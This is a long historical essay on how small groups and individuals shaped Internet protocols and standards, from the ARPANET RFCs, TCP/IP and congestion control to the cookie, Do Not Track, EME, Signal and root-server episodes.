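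The more parties that must support a new protocol, the fewer connections it works for. Suppose half of the machines on the Internet, chosen at random, support it. The protocol works for half of all connections if only one end must support it, a quarter if both ends must, and about one in a thousand if ten routers along the path must. Google's own traffic was an exception because its two ends were not chosen at random.

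*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) reached a similar conclusion by comparing past successes and failures. It found that early success depended most on whether a protocol met a real need and whether early adopters benefited even if the rest of the Internet did nothing. It also helps if the organisations that have to make the change gain most from it. Freely available code helped too, and often mattered more than technical merit. Many engineers credit IPv4's open code for its success over IPX, a rival from the software company Novell that was arguably better designed at first.

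Good technical design had very little effect on early success. Many of the successful protocols began outside the IETF, which improved them once they were already succeeding, and Thaler and Aboba thought many would fail IETF review today. This is more encouraging for a small team with working software than for someone whose influence consists of writing careful specifications.

The evidence is a handful of case studies chosen after their outcomes were known. Once a protocol has succeeded, people can easily conclude that it met a real need. It is more useful to ask whether one organisation can benefit from adopting a protocol alone, because an engineer can usually answer that before anyone adopts it.

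The cases here mostly fit that test. NAT spread quickly because each user benefited whether or not others adopted it, and QUIC did because one company ran both ends of the connection. IPv6 and DNSSEC spread slowly because many separate parties had to do the work of adopting them, and each party's benefit depended on the others. HTTPS adoption was slow at first, then sped up without any change to the way it encrypts a page. Browsers already supported it, so once certificates were free and automatic, a site could adopt it with almost no expense or effort and protect nearly all its visitors at once.

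Peter Eckersley, who later helped create Let's Encrypt, proposed a system called Sovereign Keys in 2011 to make encrypted connections harder to forge. It required changes to browsers as well as websites, and it never came into wide use. Let's Encrypt issued certificates that existing browsers already accepted. The two projects had somewhat different aims, but the contrast suggests that someone without a popular browser or a large network should look for a version of their goal that benefits each adopter individually. Some goals may have no such version. Filtering out forged addresses probably doesn't, because it mostly protects other people's networks.

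## The people who built the early Internet and Web

Let's Encrypt improved a Web that other people had already designed. Those designers seem more likely to have steered the Internet, because they chose its basic rules when there was hardly anyone to persuade. Bunk's *Counter-Histories of the Internet*, a review of two books, describes most existing histories as either heroic, crediting brilliant inventors, or deterministic, crediting forces such as Cold War policy. Some of the best evidence on the question comes from designers who played down their own part.

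### Students with no authority

The US Defense Department's ARPANET began running in late 1969. Officials and contractors built the hardware, but an informal group of graduate students, who called themselves the Network Working Group, wrote the rules by which its computers exchanged data. They circulated their ideas as Requests for Comments (RFCs). According to Bucknall and colleagues, the students chose that title to sound informal. Anyone could say anything in an RFC, and none of it was official. Steve Crocker, who wrote the first one in April 1969, later recalled his fear of offending whoever the official protocol designers were. Another of the students, Jon Postel, edited the series for decades.

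The students' protocol, the Network Control Program, lasted little more than ten years. It assumed a single uniform network, so it could not handle the different packet sizes and delays of the radio and satellite networks that the department's research agency, DARPA, was soon building. The RFC series, by contrast, is still in use after 57 years.

Somebody would have written a first protocol anyway, because the ARPANET was useless without one. But a contractor would probably have issued it as a finished specification, which outsiders would have found harder to challenge than a note asking for comments. The habit of open discussion was therefore the students' most lasting contribution, and the one least likely to have come from someone else. They wrote informally because they had no authority, and could hardly have intended to create a way of governing a worldwide network.

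### A simple network with the work done at the edges

In *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, David Clark (1988) credits Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf with the original vision for TCP/IP. In 1973 they saw that a suitable protocol could join the ARPANET to the new radio and satellite networks, and they guided the project from positions at DARPA until TCP and IP became Defense Department standards. Clark took charge of the architecture in 1981, and in 2013 he reissued his paper with comments on what he and his colleagues had missed.

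The military wanted a network that would keep working after losing some of its parts. Some earlier networks kept a record of each conversation in the switches along the path, so the failure of one switch could end the conversation. TCP/IP keeps that record only in the two communicating computers, an arrangement Clark calls fate-sharing. If a router fails halfway through a file transfer, later packets take another path, and the two computers continue from where they stopped. The record is lost only if one of those computers fails, which would end the conversation anyway.

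Routers can forward data without interpreting it, so anyone can invent a new use for the network by writing software for the computers at each end. Two of the best-known individual contributions, Van Jacobson's method for controlling congestion and Tim Berners-Lee's Web, spread without any change to the routers.

Cerf and Kahn's first proposal changed before engineers deployed it. It had one protocol instead of today's separate TCP and IP, and it put no particular emphasis on datagrams, packets that routers forward without remembering earlier ones. Early work on sending speech helped change the design. TCP resends a missing packet and holds back the packets behind it, but a listener would rather miss a fraction of a second of sound than wait. The designers therefore left reliable delivery to TCP, moved addressing and forwarding into IP, and added the User Datagram Protocol (UDP) for programs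 that needed to avoid the delay. Google's QUIC relied on UDP more than thirty years later. Clark counts hundreds of contributors over the project's first 15 years.

He also ranked the project's seven goals. Survival came first, and accountability, which meant tracking who used the network's resources, came last. He thought the designers of a commercial network would have reversed the order.

| Decision | Reason at the time | Later consequence |
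|---|---|---|
| Keep records of conversations only at the ends | Traffic could survive failed routers | New uses needed no change to the network, but it had few ways to discipline a badly behaved computer |
| Fix the length of addresses | Routers struggled to read variable-length ones at full speed | A shortage of addresses |
| Provide few tools for accounting | In wartime, working mattered more than billing | No built-in way to charge for use |
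| Leave out encryption and proof of a sender's identity | The users were a small group of trusted academics | Decades of additions such as HTTPS |

The choice of address length had large effects that have lasted about 45 years. In the mid-1970s somebody proposed variable-length addresses, but the designers rejected them because routers had to keep up with lines carrying 1.5 megabits per second. The designers only wanted to make the routers of the day practical. In 2013 Clark noted that his list of goals had not mentioned longevity, and called this "probably a significant oversight".

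The lack of security was partly deliberate. Bucknall and colleagues quote an argument from the period that scholars should not have to wall themselves off, and that walls would not stop colleagues skilled enough to climb them. Around the time of the Morris worm, Steve Bellovin pointed out that TCP/IP could not verify a packet's stated source address. Operators are still reluctant to install the filters that would help. Clark found it odd that his 1988 paper never used the word "security", and he could no longer reconstruct what the designers had been thinking. The designers were making rules for people they knew, which is a clear case of Collingridge's dilemma. A more secure design might also have been too slow for the computers of the 1970s, in which case it might never have spread.

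Cerf and Kahn, the two people with the best claim to have designed the Internet, did not get everything they asked for. Their first paper described accounting as an important function of the protocols and routers, but the project gave it little attention, and by 1988 the Internet still had few tools for it.

### Some network was coming

Paul Baran and Donald Davies invented packet switching independently, Baran in the early 1960s at RAND, an American research institute, and Davies in 1965 at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In France, Louis Pouzin's CYCLADES network was using datagrams before TCP/IP existed. In *The Contingent Internet*, Clark (2016) considers a world without a global computer network highly improbable. He says the idea was "in the air" in the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider was already predicting teleconferencing, instant messaging and online tax returns.

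The founders also had a military budget and a customer that could order an entire network to adopt their protocol. Someone with an equally good design but no such customer might have achieved very little. Some of what looks like personal influence came from their positions at DARPA, which other competent engineers could have filled.

But Clark also argues that if the inventors had chosen other careers, we would have a very different Internet. The rival designs make this plausible. In Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM), which many telephone companies favoured, a computer had to request capacity from the network before sending data. A network that handles such requests can guarantee good service, but it can also refuse or charge for them. In France, the Minitel network billed people for many services by the minute through their telephone accounts. The Bunk review describes a hypothetical Web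 where entering a new site costs a few cents, and suggests that fake news might spread more slowly there.

### The contest with OSI

The best comparison for TCP/IP is Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which lost despite having more official support. Its designers worked through national delegations and aimed to complete the specifications before anyone built products. Bucknall and colleagues explain that reconciling so many interests made the specifications so complex that manufacturers struggled to build products that worked together. TCP/IP's engineers tested their software and revised the specifications as they learned. After 1993 the growth of the Web made TCP/IP practically impossible to displace, and American and European requirements to use OSI faded.

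If government money and support had determined the outcome, OSI would probably have won. But its defeat doesn't show that Cerf and Kahn's personal choices were decisive. TCP/IP already had users, free code and a process for correcting mistakes, and many people had contributed to each. As Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* points out, nobody can rerun the contest to see which advantage mattered most.

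An OSI victory would have changed less than one might expect, because OSI's designers had borrowed the datagram from the Internet for one version of their system. But that version allowed addresses up to 20 bytes long, while IPv4 addresses have only four, so the world might never have run short of addresses.

By 1992, some of the people who had built the Internet could no longer choose its next address format. That year the board that oversaw Internet standards, which included several of them, proposed basing a new version of IP on the OSI protocol. IETF participants objected so strongly that the board backed down. At a meeting that summer, Clark summed up the participants' attitude as "We reject: kings, presidents and voting".

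### Three lines of code

In October 1986 the Internet suffered the first of a series of collapses. Jacobson (1988) reports in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* that the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. At that speed, a page of text would take about seven minutes to send.

The senders were making the congestion worse. A computer on a fast local network could send a burst of packets at 200 times the rate the long-distance line could carry. The packets queued or got lost, and the sender retransmitted them, often when they were only late. In one case that Jacobson recorded, the connection used only 35 per cent of the available capacity productively, and the sender transmitted some of the data five times.

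Jacobson and Mike Karels, who oversaw Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, gave each sender a limit on the number of unacknowledged packets it could have in transit. They called this limit the congestion window, and it changes as follows:

1. A new connection starts with a window of one packet.
2. Each acknowledgement adds one packet to the window, so the window doubles with every round trip, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. This stage is called slow start.
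3. If an acknowledgement does not arrive in time, the sender assumes that congestion has destroyed the packet. It notes half of its current window, returns to one packet and starts doubling again.
4. When the window reaches the noted value, it grows by only one packet per round trip until the next loss.

Suppose a sender loses a packet when its window is 16. It needs three round trips to get back to 8, and eight more to reach 16. (Later versions usually skip the restart and continue from half.) The general rule is:

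after a loss: new window = ½ × old window

after a round trip without loss: new window = old window + 1

When a network is congested, traffic left over from each interval joins the new arrivals in the next. Queues can therefore grow exponentially, so senders slow down sharply to reduce their traffic at least as fast. They speed up gradually because a network is easy to overload and slow to recover.

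Jacobson and Karels also improved the timer that a sender uses to decide when to treat a packet as lost. Round-trip times can vary by a factor of 16 on a network running at 75 per cent of capacity, but the old timer could handle loads of only about 30 per cent.

In a February 1988 email, which Braden (1994) later reposted to a mailing list, Jacobson wrote that there was "not a whole lot that's original" in the two men's work. Raj Jain, an engineer at the computer maker DEC, had published a method much like slow start several months earlier, though they did not know it at the time. After hearing Jain speak at an IETF meeting, they copied his policy for shrinking and growing the window but chose their own numbers. This evidence suggests that someone else would soon have found the mathematics.

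Jacobson and Karels's choice of warning signal was much harder to replace. Jain wanted routers to mark a new bit in each packet when congestion began, which required changing every router. Jacobson and Karels used lost packets as the warning, and networks already lost packets. Explicit Congestion Notification, a later standard similar to Jain's idea, took well over a decade to gain wide support on web servers. If the fix in the late 1980s had depended on Jain's signal, the collapses might have continued for years.

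Their solution spread through a single software distribution. Berkeley Unix was the de facto standard operating system on the ARPANET, and Karels could add the new code to it. Partridge (2004), in a message to an Internet history mailing list, recalled that news of the patch spread by word of mouth, and that the old software was so bad that the patch improved performance even for someone who was the only one to install it. The IETF required congestion control in October 1989, long after the patch had begun to circulate. Systems Approach adds that only a few operating systems had to change, and that the people who could change them were a small community.

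Accounts differ on whether this saved the Internet. *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* (2018), published by ESnet, a network that Jacobson's old laboratory runs, credits his algorithms with preventing a collapse. But Jacobson had said in the Internet Hall of Fame's *Van Jacobson Denies Averting Internet Meltdown in 1980s* (2012) that the problems "weren't going to cause total disaster". Clark's 2013 comments are closer to ESnet's account, because he remembered congestion so bad that the network was in danger of not working at all.

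Even on Jacobson's modest account, this is the strongest case of steering among the early engineers. He and Karels wanted the network to remain usable under heavy load, and it did. Their approach has lasted nearly forty years. They deserve more credit for finding a version that worked without changes to the routers, and for distributing it in a way that would reach most of the Internet, than for the algorithms themselves.

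### The Web and its price

Berners-Lee proposed the Web in 1989 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Shah and Kesan describe his early plan to link the laboratory's telephone book, conference information, help files and a remote library. By 1991 he and Robert Cailliau had written a browser and a server. Hypertext, which lets a reader follow links from one document to another, was already decades old, but Berners-Lee's version let anyone on the Internet link to anyone else's documents without asking permission.

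The Web had a serious rival in Gopher, a system that organised online documents into menus. The University of Minnesota released it in 1991, and in early 1993 it was still more widely used than the Web. That year the university announced that it would charge some users of its server software. Berners-Lee and Cailliau had been lobbying CERN, which declared on 30 April 1993 that anyone could use the Web's software without paying. The Web overtook Gopher within about a year.

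Gopher might have lost to the Web even without its fee, because a very good Web browser, Mosaic, came out in the same year. Mosaic was developed at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. Within a year of starting work, its programmers had versions for Unix, Windows and the Macintosh, and it introduced millions of people to the Web. No evidence separates the effect of the fee from the effect of Mosaic.

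Free software also helped others build on the Web. NCSA based its server on CERN's code and gave it away. NCSA's programmers then left to found Netscape, whose servers cost several thousand dollars. After they left, users of the free NCSA server combined their fixes and created Apache, which became the most popular web server. If CERN had reserved the right to charge, companies and volunteers would have had reason to be more cautious about doing this work.

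Someone else would probably have produced popular hypertext for the Internet within a few years. It might have belonged to a company such as Microsoft or America Online, and network effects could then have kept its fees or restrictions in place for decades. The free release is therefore a better example of steering than the invention. Berners-Lee and Cailliau wanted a Web that anyone could use, and they persuaded their managers to make it permanently free, while Gopher's owner chose differently. Their managers must have been easier to persuade because their physics laboratory did not depend on software sales.

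### The designers who left no history

Most histories start with a technology that succeeded and then look for the people behind it, which can lead to survivorship bias. Suppose 20 teams each have a good design, work hard and share their code, and luck makes one of them dominant. A biographer of the winning team will find vision, persistence and openness. Few people write about the other 19 teams, so a reader might conclude that these qualities bring success, although 95 per cent of the teams that had them failed.

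The history of networking has many such losers. Systems Approach says its author, who worked on ATM, was one of many people in the 1980s who thought it might take over the world. ATM's supporters already called TCP/IP a "legacy" protocol. Steve Deering, an early IP engineer, replied correctly that ATM would never be successful enough to become a legacy protocol. If ATM had won, historians might now credit its designers with foresight.

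Histories can also give one member of a successful team too much credit. Jacobson thought his name had become attached to congestion control because he gave the presentations while Karels was busy with other problems. Marc Andreessen of NCSA became famous for Mosaic, but when his supervisor first suggested in 1992 that he write a browser, he reportedly asked, "What's a browser?" A colleague, Dave Thompson, had gotten him interested in the Web by demonstrating it, and at least one journalist has argued that Mosaic was Thompson's idea.

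### What the founders could not change

The founders' later projects offer a fairer test, because nobody selected those projects for their success. In 1988 Clark suggested that the Internet's next generation might need a better building block than the datagram. Routers would keep information about "flows", sequences of related packets, which would make it easier to share capacity and account for its use. The Internet still runs on datagrams. Clark also expected that better tools for managing routes between organisations would be the most important change of the next few years. People were setting up these routes by hand at the time, and in 2013 he wrote that "we are not yet really beyond that stage".

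Jacobson estimated in early 1988 that he and Karels had completed about a third of what clearly needed to be done about congestion. The next major step was to have routers detect congestion early and signal the senders. Twenty-five years later, Clark still saw too little enthusiasm among engineers to deploy even a one-bit signal of congestion. Jacobson was by then among the most respected engineers in the field, but this step depended on equipment that thousands of operators controlled.

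Berners-Lee's first browser let people edit pages as well as read them, because he wanted readers to be authors too. Mosaic only displayed pages, and most people first encountered the Web that way. Berners-Lee had also designed the Web without a way for sites to recognize returning visitors, which Netscape added with cookies.

Clark said of the early group's plans that "we consistently underestimated what was going to happen", according to the History News Network's *One of the Internet’s pioneers says he was inspired by his research*. The founders did not regain their early influence as they became more experienced and famous. In 2006 Jacobson joined the research company PARC to develop a new kind of network, organised around pieces of content instead of connections between machines. He told Wired in 2012 that the communications level of the network needed a revolution like the one the Web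 had brought to users. His 1988 slow start algorithm took three lines of code in one operating system, but the new network needed many software makers and network operators to change together, and it has not replaced TCP/IP.

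## Later campaigns to change the Internet's direction

By the mid-1990s companies had begun to earn money from the Web, and some depended on features that other people wanted to change. Engineers and campaigners kept trying to change the Internet anyway, with mixed results.

### A rule against third-party cookies

In December 1995 eight people formed an IETF sub-group, led by David Kristol of Bell Labs, to write a standard for cookies. Kristol had his own design, in which sites could no longer recognize visitors once they closed the browser. The IETF adopted Netscape's design instead, largely because, as Shah and Kesan explain, it already worked and was widely used.

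The sub-group wrote its rule on tracking in February 1996. Koen Holtman had foreseen that companies could track people with third-party cookies, which are set by a company other than the site being viewed. He persuaded the others that Europeans would object, since the European Union had just issued a directive on consent to the processing of personal data. The draft required browsers to refuse these cookies unless the user turned on a setting to accept them. DoubleClick, later a leading advertising network, was one month old, and the sub-group was only vaguely aware that such businesses existed.

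Collingridge's dilemma fits this case less well than it first appears. These engineers foresaw the harm while the industry was tiny, but they didn't control a browser and were too slow. They essentially finished the document in seven months, and the IETF took another seven to publish it, partly because its steering group wanted stricter wording on privacy. By the time it appeared in February 1997, advertising networks were common and Microsoft's browser had become a serious rival to Netscape's.

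The networks, most of which had not known about the rule, protested, but the working group kept it. The two browsers handled other features of the new standard differently, so the group had to revise the document, which took until October 2000. A participant who worked for a major vendor told Kristol that the company would never support the standard. Kristol kept working on it, although his employer, Bell Labs, had no stake in the result.

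He won the argument over the text, but the browser makers did not follow it. Netscape and Microsoft gave their browsers away and sold server software, so their paying customers were website owners, many of whom wanted targeted advertising. Users put little pressure on them to do otherwise. In 2001 the measurement company WebSideStory examined over a billion page views and found that people rejected fewer than 1 per cent of cookies.

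Netscape added a setting that refused third-party cookies, but left it off by default. The dispute also drew attention from the press and regulators, which Kristol thought might matter more in the long run than the standard.

### Twenty years later, in some browsers

Apple was the first large browser maker to adopt something like the sub-group's default. An early version of its Safari browser blocked many third-party cookies, though advertisers found ways around the block. Web Policy's *The Trouble with ID Cookies* identified four companies that were still placing these cookies, and concluded that Google and Vibrant Media had intentionally bypassed the block.

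Apple tightened the restrictions from 2017, and in March 2020 Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default. WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More*, by the team that builds Safari's engine, describes this as a smaller change than it might seem, because Safari was already blocking most third-party cookies. Trackers had moved their identifiers into other browser storage. Safari now deletes a site's data from that storage if someone uses the browser for seven days without interacting with the site.

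Apple earns most of its money from devices, so it had much less to lose than an advertising company. It might well have chosen this default even if the IETF had never addressed cookies. Twenty-four years earlier, the sub-group had correctly judged what users would want, but that doesn't show it caused the change.

Google announced in early 2020 that Chrome would follow. It planned to replace third-party cookies with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. One of them, Topics, would have the browser infer a person's interests from recent browsing and show advertisers only a few broad categories, occasionally including a random one.

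Britain's competition authority was concerned that the change would strengthen Google's advertising business. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Google was ready for a full phase-out in January 2024 when the authority ordered a pause. Google moved the date to early 2025, then removed it from its timeline in July 2024. Meyer (2024) blamed regulators and advertisers in *Google's cookie plan crumbles after regulators and advertisers refuse to bite*. In April 2025 Google decided to leave the cookies as they were and not to add a new prompt asking users to choose. *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (Chavez, 2025) cited "divergent perspectives" among publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers.

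*The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) is based on weekly visits to the 10,000 most popular websites from June 2025 to January 2026. Of the 265 organisations that had registered to use the Sandbox's more sensitive tools, only 50 used any part of it in the first week and 41 in the last. Ordinary third-party cookies were still on 70 to 75 per cent of the sites. Google retired most of the Sandbox in October 2025, and *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) gave low adoption as one reason.

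One part of the Sandbox that did spread was partitioned cookies, which about half the sites used. These give an embedded service, such as a chat window, a separate memory for each website, so it cannot connect a person's visits. Firefox has separated third-party cookies this way by default since 2021. A service that marks its cookies as partitioned can keep working in stricter browsers, whatever other companies do. Advertisers had no comparable reason to adopt Topics while the old cookies still worked in Chrome.

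### A request that nobody had to obey

Do Not Track was an attempt to get around the browser makers' reluctance by asking the trackers to stop. The idea of asking through a header, a line the browser adds to each request for a page or image, dates from 2009. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Breaking News* credits Chris Soghoian with programming the first such header. People could already opt out of targeted advertising by collecting a special cookie from each company, but they lost the opt-out whenever they cleared their cookies.

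Stamm (2011) proposed the header for Firefox. His employer, Mozilla, acknowledged a "chicken and egg problem", since websites had no reason to look for a signal that browsers didn't send. The browser makers quickly solved their half of the problem, with Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari adding the header in 2011 and Chrome in late 2012. The US Federal Trade Commission had already endorsed the idea.

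The Do Not Track header was only a request, and trackers had no duty to respond to it, just as automated visitors have no duty to obey robots.txt, the file in which website owners ask them to stay away. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) sets out practices to which a server "may claim adherence". The W3C formed a group in September 2011 to agree on what obeying the signal would involve, and its members argued for years, including over what counted as tracking.

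In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers replied that the signal would then no longer express the user's choice. If 5 per cent of people turn the signal on, an advertiser that obeys it loses at most 5 per cent of its profiles, but if every browser sends it automatically, the advertiser could lose them all. Companies were therefore less likely to honour Do Not Track the more people used it, which made a compromise difficult.

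The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the industry, left the W3C group in 2013, around the time that one of the group's chairs resigned. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because, as Jia (2019) put it, "adoption has not proceeded". Participants disagreed about who was responsible. A draft of the final note said that too few W3C members had been willing to implement the standard, but Seltzer, who worked for the W3C, thought the problem was unwilling websites. Apple removed the header from Safari a month after the group closed. University of Oxford (2020) points out that an unusual combination of browser settings can identify a person, so a request for privacy could itself help companies track people.

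In *Do Not Track*, Mayer and Narayanan list Peter Eckersley, a founder of Let's Encrypt, as a close collaborator. He had much the same skills, allies and reputation in both projects, but Do Not Track asked companies to give up income.

### Copy protection for Web video

Campaigners tried to stop Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a change that large companies wanted. EME lets a web page play copy-protected video without a separate plug-in. When a film starts, a closed component in the browser produces a request for a key, and the page passes the request to the video service's server. The server sends back a key that only that component can use to decrypt the video. Engineers at Google, Microsoft and Netflix published the first draft in 2012.

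Opponents objected to closed software in browsers and to its legal effects. American law prohibits breaking copy protection, often even for a lawful purpose, so researchers who looked for security flaws in the software could be sued. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, then a W3C member, proposed that members promise not to sue them. The members did not agree, and in July 2017 Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's director, approved EME without the promise. The Foundation gathered enough support to force an appeal, the first in the W3C's history. Members voted 108 to 57 in favour of EME, with 20 abstentions. The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and the Foundation resigned the same day.

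If 26 members had switched sides, the opponents would have won by one vote. EME would have lost the W3C's endorsement but would probably have kept its users, because every major browser already supported it. Mozilla disliked EME but had given in three years earlier, for fear that people would abandon Firefox if it couldn't play their films. Xavier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies usually bring a specification to the W3C after they have built it.

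The promise not to sue was a better target because it would have changed what researchers could safely do, and the companies could have accepted it without rebuilding anything. The campaigners had the most leverage before the vote, while the companies still wanted the W3C's approval, but even then the companies could have published the specification elsewhere.

### New IP

Huawei had far more engineers and money than any of these campaigners. In September 2019, it and several Chinese partners asked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, to begin work on New IP, a replacement for the Internet Protocol. New IP would have addresses of varying lengths and could guarantee that data arrived within a set time, for uses such as remote surgery. Critics feared it would also help governments and operators identify people and cut them off.

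Huawei was then the second-largest employer of RFC authors, but it took this proposal to the ITU, whose members are governments. The IETF replied in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that existing protocols couldn't be extended to meet these needs. European governments and Europe's regional Internet registry also objected. The ITU did not take up the plan, and Huawei has since promoted extensions to IPv6.

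The ITU's approval might not have helped much, since OSI had failed despite similar backing. New IP's guarantees would have required new equipment all along a packet's path, and operators outside China had no urgent need for it. Huawei could build routers that supported the protocol, but it couldn't create demand for them among other companies' customers.

### Surveillance as an attack

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that American and British agencies were collecting Internet traffic on an enormous scale. At an IETF meeting that November, participants, who register their opinions by humming, overwhelmingly favoured treating such collection as an attack. Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig wrote up this position as RFC 7258, which the IETF published in May 2014. RFC 7258 calls for protocol designers to make mass surveillance harder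 or more expensive where they can, whatever its motive, but doesn't require them to encrypt everything.

Its influence is clearest in TLS 1.3, which the IETF completed in 2018. Earlier versions let a server use one long-term key to protect all its conversations. An agency could record the traffic, obtain the key years later and read it all. TLS 1.3 removed this method. Banks had been using it to inspect traffic inside their own data centres. In 2016 an industry group asked the IETF to keep it, but the working group refused.

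Advertisers had succeeded against the cookie rule, but commercial opponents failed here, probably because browser makers and the largest websites didn't need the old method. Banks could continue to use an older version of TLS internally, but they couldn't stop everyone else from adopting the new one.

The IETF also standardised encrypted lookups for the Domain Name System in 2016 and 2018. It could not agree to make encryption compulsory in HTTP/2, but the browser makers required it anyway, so their decision influenced the outcome more than the standard did.

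It's hard to tell how much of this would have happened without Snowden or the RFC. Google announced QUIC, with encryption built in, within weeks of the first disclosures, so it must have designed the protocol earlier. TLS 1.3 also made connections start faster, which gave websites another reason to adopt it. RFC 7258 probably mattered most in close arguments, such as the one with the banks, where it let designers refuse a request by pointing to a position the whole IETF had already taken.

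### The Signal protocol

Trevor Perrin and Moxie Marlinspike designed the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Their organisation, Open Whisper Systems, had a handful of staff and a free messaging app whose code anyone could inspect. The protocol works as follows:

1. Each phone leaves a supply of public keys on the service's server.
2. When Ana first writes to Ben, her phone uses one of his keys to create a shared secret, even if his phone is switched off.
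3. Every message has its own key. The phones calculate it from the previous state in a way that nobody can run backwards, and then delete it.
4. Whenever the conversation changes direction, the phones mix in a fresh secret.

A thief who copies the keys from Ben's phone today therefore can't use them to decrypt yesterday's messages. After Ana and Ben exchange a few more messages, the thief usually can't read new ones either.

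WhatsApp began adopting the Signal encryption protocol in 2014 and finished in April 2016, when it had over a billion users, who only had to update the app. PGP, an encryption program for email, had been available since 1991, but both correspondents had to install it and manage their own keys, and few people ever did.

WhatsApp's leaders had their own reasons to agree. The service carried no advertising, so it didn't need to read messages, and its co-founder Jan Koum had grown up under surveillance in Soviet Ukraine. Perrin and Marlinspike needed only one company's consent, and its founders already shared their aim.

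WhatsApp might have encrypted its messages without Signal's developers, since Apple had encrypted its own messaging service in 2011, but it would probably have chosen a weaker or less open design. The Signal protocol soon spread to other large services, including Skype and Facebook Messenger. The protocol does not hide from WhatsApp who is writing to whom. The developers' effort was as successful as Let's Encrypt by the tests of intention, size and persistence, and it needed fewer people to agree.

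### When small groups succeed

| Campaign | Who had to act | Who stood to gain | Working version at the start | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie rule (1997) | Two browser makers | Users | Not as a default | Main browsers still accepted most third-party cookies |
| Do Not Track (2011) | Browser makers and every tracking company | Users | In browsers only | Browsers sent it, few companies obeyed |
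| Surveillance as an attack (2014) | IETF participants, then makers of browsers and servers | Users, large websites | Yes, older versions of TLS | TLS 1.3 and encrypted lookups in use |
| Signal in WhatsApp (2016) | One company | Users, WhatsApp | Yes | On by default for about two billion people |
| EME (2017) | Browser makers and video services | Video services, browser makers | Yes | In general use |
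| New IP (2019) | Governments, then operators worldwide | Huawei, some governments | Not on public networks | Not adopted |
| Chrome's cookie phase-out (2020) | Google, with a regulator watching | Users, possibly Google | No | Abandoned |

In these campaigns, small groups succeeded when a few large implementers had their own reasons to adopt what the group had made. The cookie rule failed even though it needed only two implementers. Huawei was a large implementer with a strong motive, but it failed because it needed thousands of others to join in.

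Formal approval had little to do with adoption. In *Human Rights Are Not a Bug*, ten Oever argues that proposals rarely advance in Internet governance unless they suit a well-represented group. The IETF did approve the cookie rule, so his argument describes adoption better than publication. He also mentions status code 451, which a website can use to tell visitors that it has withheld a page for legal reasons. The IETF approved it after a long debate, but visitors rarely see it, partly because hosts and governments decide whether to use it.

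Chrome's phase-out doesn't fit the pattern neatly. Google controlled the most popular browser and had said publicly that it wanted the change, but it also sold advertising, and a regulator could make it wait. Outsiders can't tell whether Google became unable to go ahead or stopped wanting to. The case shows how easily the pattern becomes circular if people treat a company's adoption of something as proof that it had a good reason to adopt it. A campaigner has to judge the company's reasons beforehand, for example by asking who pays it.

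A law can also give companies a reason to comply. IAPP had suggested that regulators might one day force companies to respect a signal like Do Not Track. In 2020 a small group that included Ashkan Soltani, who had worked on Do Not Track, launched Global Privacy Control, a header that is technically almost the same. California's privacy law already gave people the right to stop companies from selling their data, and the state told businesses to treat the header as a use of that right. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to honor the header. Global Privacy Control applies only to people whom such laws protect.

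The pattern also limits the credit a small group can claim. The more an implementer wants a change, the more likely it is to make the change without help, as Apple probably would have done with cookies. Perrin and Marlinspike had more influence because WhatsApp wanted encryption but had not settled on a design, and theirs was ready to use.

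## People who hold control points: platform owners, maintainers and registries

Signal's developers needed WhatsApp to agree, but some people can change what millions of others use without asking, because they hold a control point. A control point is a position, such as a registry, a default setting or a maintainer's account, from which one party can affect many others. Even systems that look decentralised usually have some. The ARPANET's switches chose routes independently, but Mathew points out that a single contractor monitored and managed them all, because the network would otherwise have been too unreliable.

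### Jon Postel and the root servers

Jon Postel, the long-time editor of the RFC series, also kept the Internet's lists of names and numbers. He did this work at the University of Southern California under a US Defense Department contract and called the operation the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

A computer looking up a name such as example.com may have to start at a root server, which sends back the addresses of the servers for .com. In 1998 there were 13 root servers, run by universities, companies and government agencies in several countries. Twelve of them copied the root zone, the file that lists endings such as .com, from the thirteenth, server A. The company Network Solutions ran server A under an agreement with the US government. Whoever controlled the file on server A could add or remove an ending for the whole world.

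On 28 January 1998, Postel emailed the operators of the servers that neither Network Solutions nor the government ran, asking them to copy the file from a machine at his own institute. Users noticed nothing because that machine held an exact copy of the master file. But according to Froomkin (2000), a legal history of the name system, the change would eventually have let Postel create new endings on his own.

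Most of the operators complied. Tech Monitor reported at the time that five servers had switched, while later accounts give the number as eight. Domain Mondo's *The day Jon Postel freed internet root* (2015) reprints a newspaper interview with Gerry Sneeringer, whose department ran the server at the University of Maryland. "If Jon asks us to point somewhere else, we'll do it," he said. Postel had also helped decide who ran these servers. According to RSSAC's *History of the Root Server System* (2016), he approved several additions and chose the criteria for placing the newest ones.

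Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on Internet policy, told Postel to reverse the change. Magaziner was later reported to have warned him of criminal charges, though Froomkin finds it unclear which law would have applied. On 3 February Postel told the operators that the "test" was complete and asked them to return to server A, ending the six-day episode.

Participants still disagree about what Postel was trying to do. Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, published Postel's emails. In the first, Postel called the change a "small step" towards IANA publishing the root zone itself and did not mention a test. Magaziner told Simon that Postel had suggested the word "test" to save face. Dave Crocker, another engineer, maintained that Postel was preparing in case Network Solutions broke away with the master copy.

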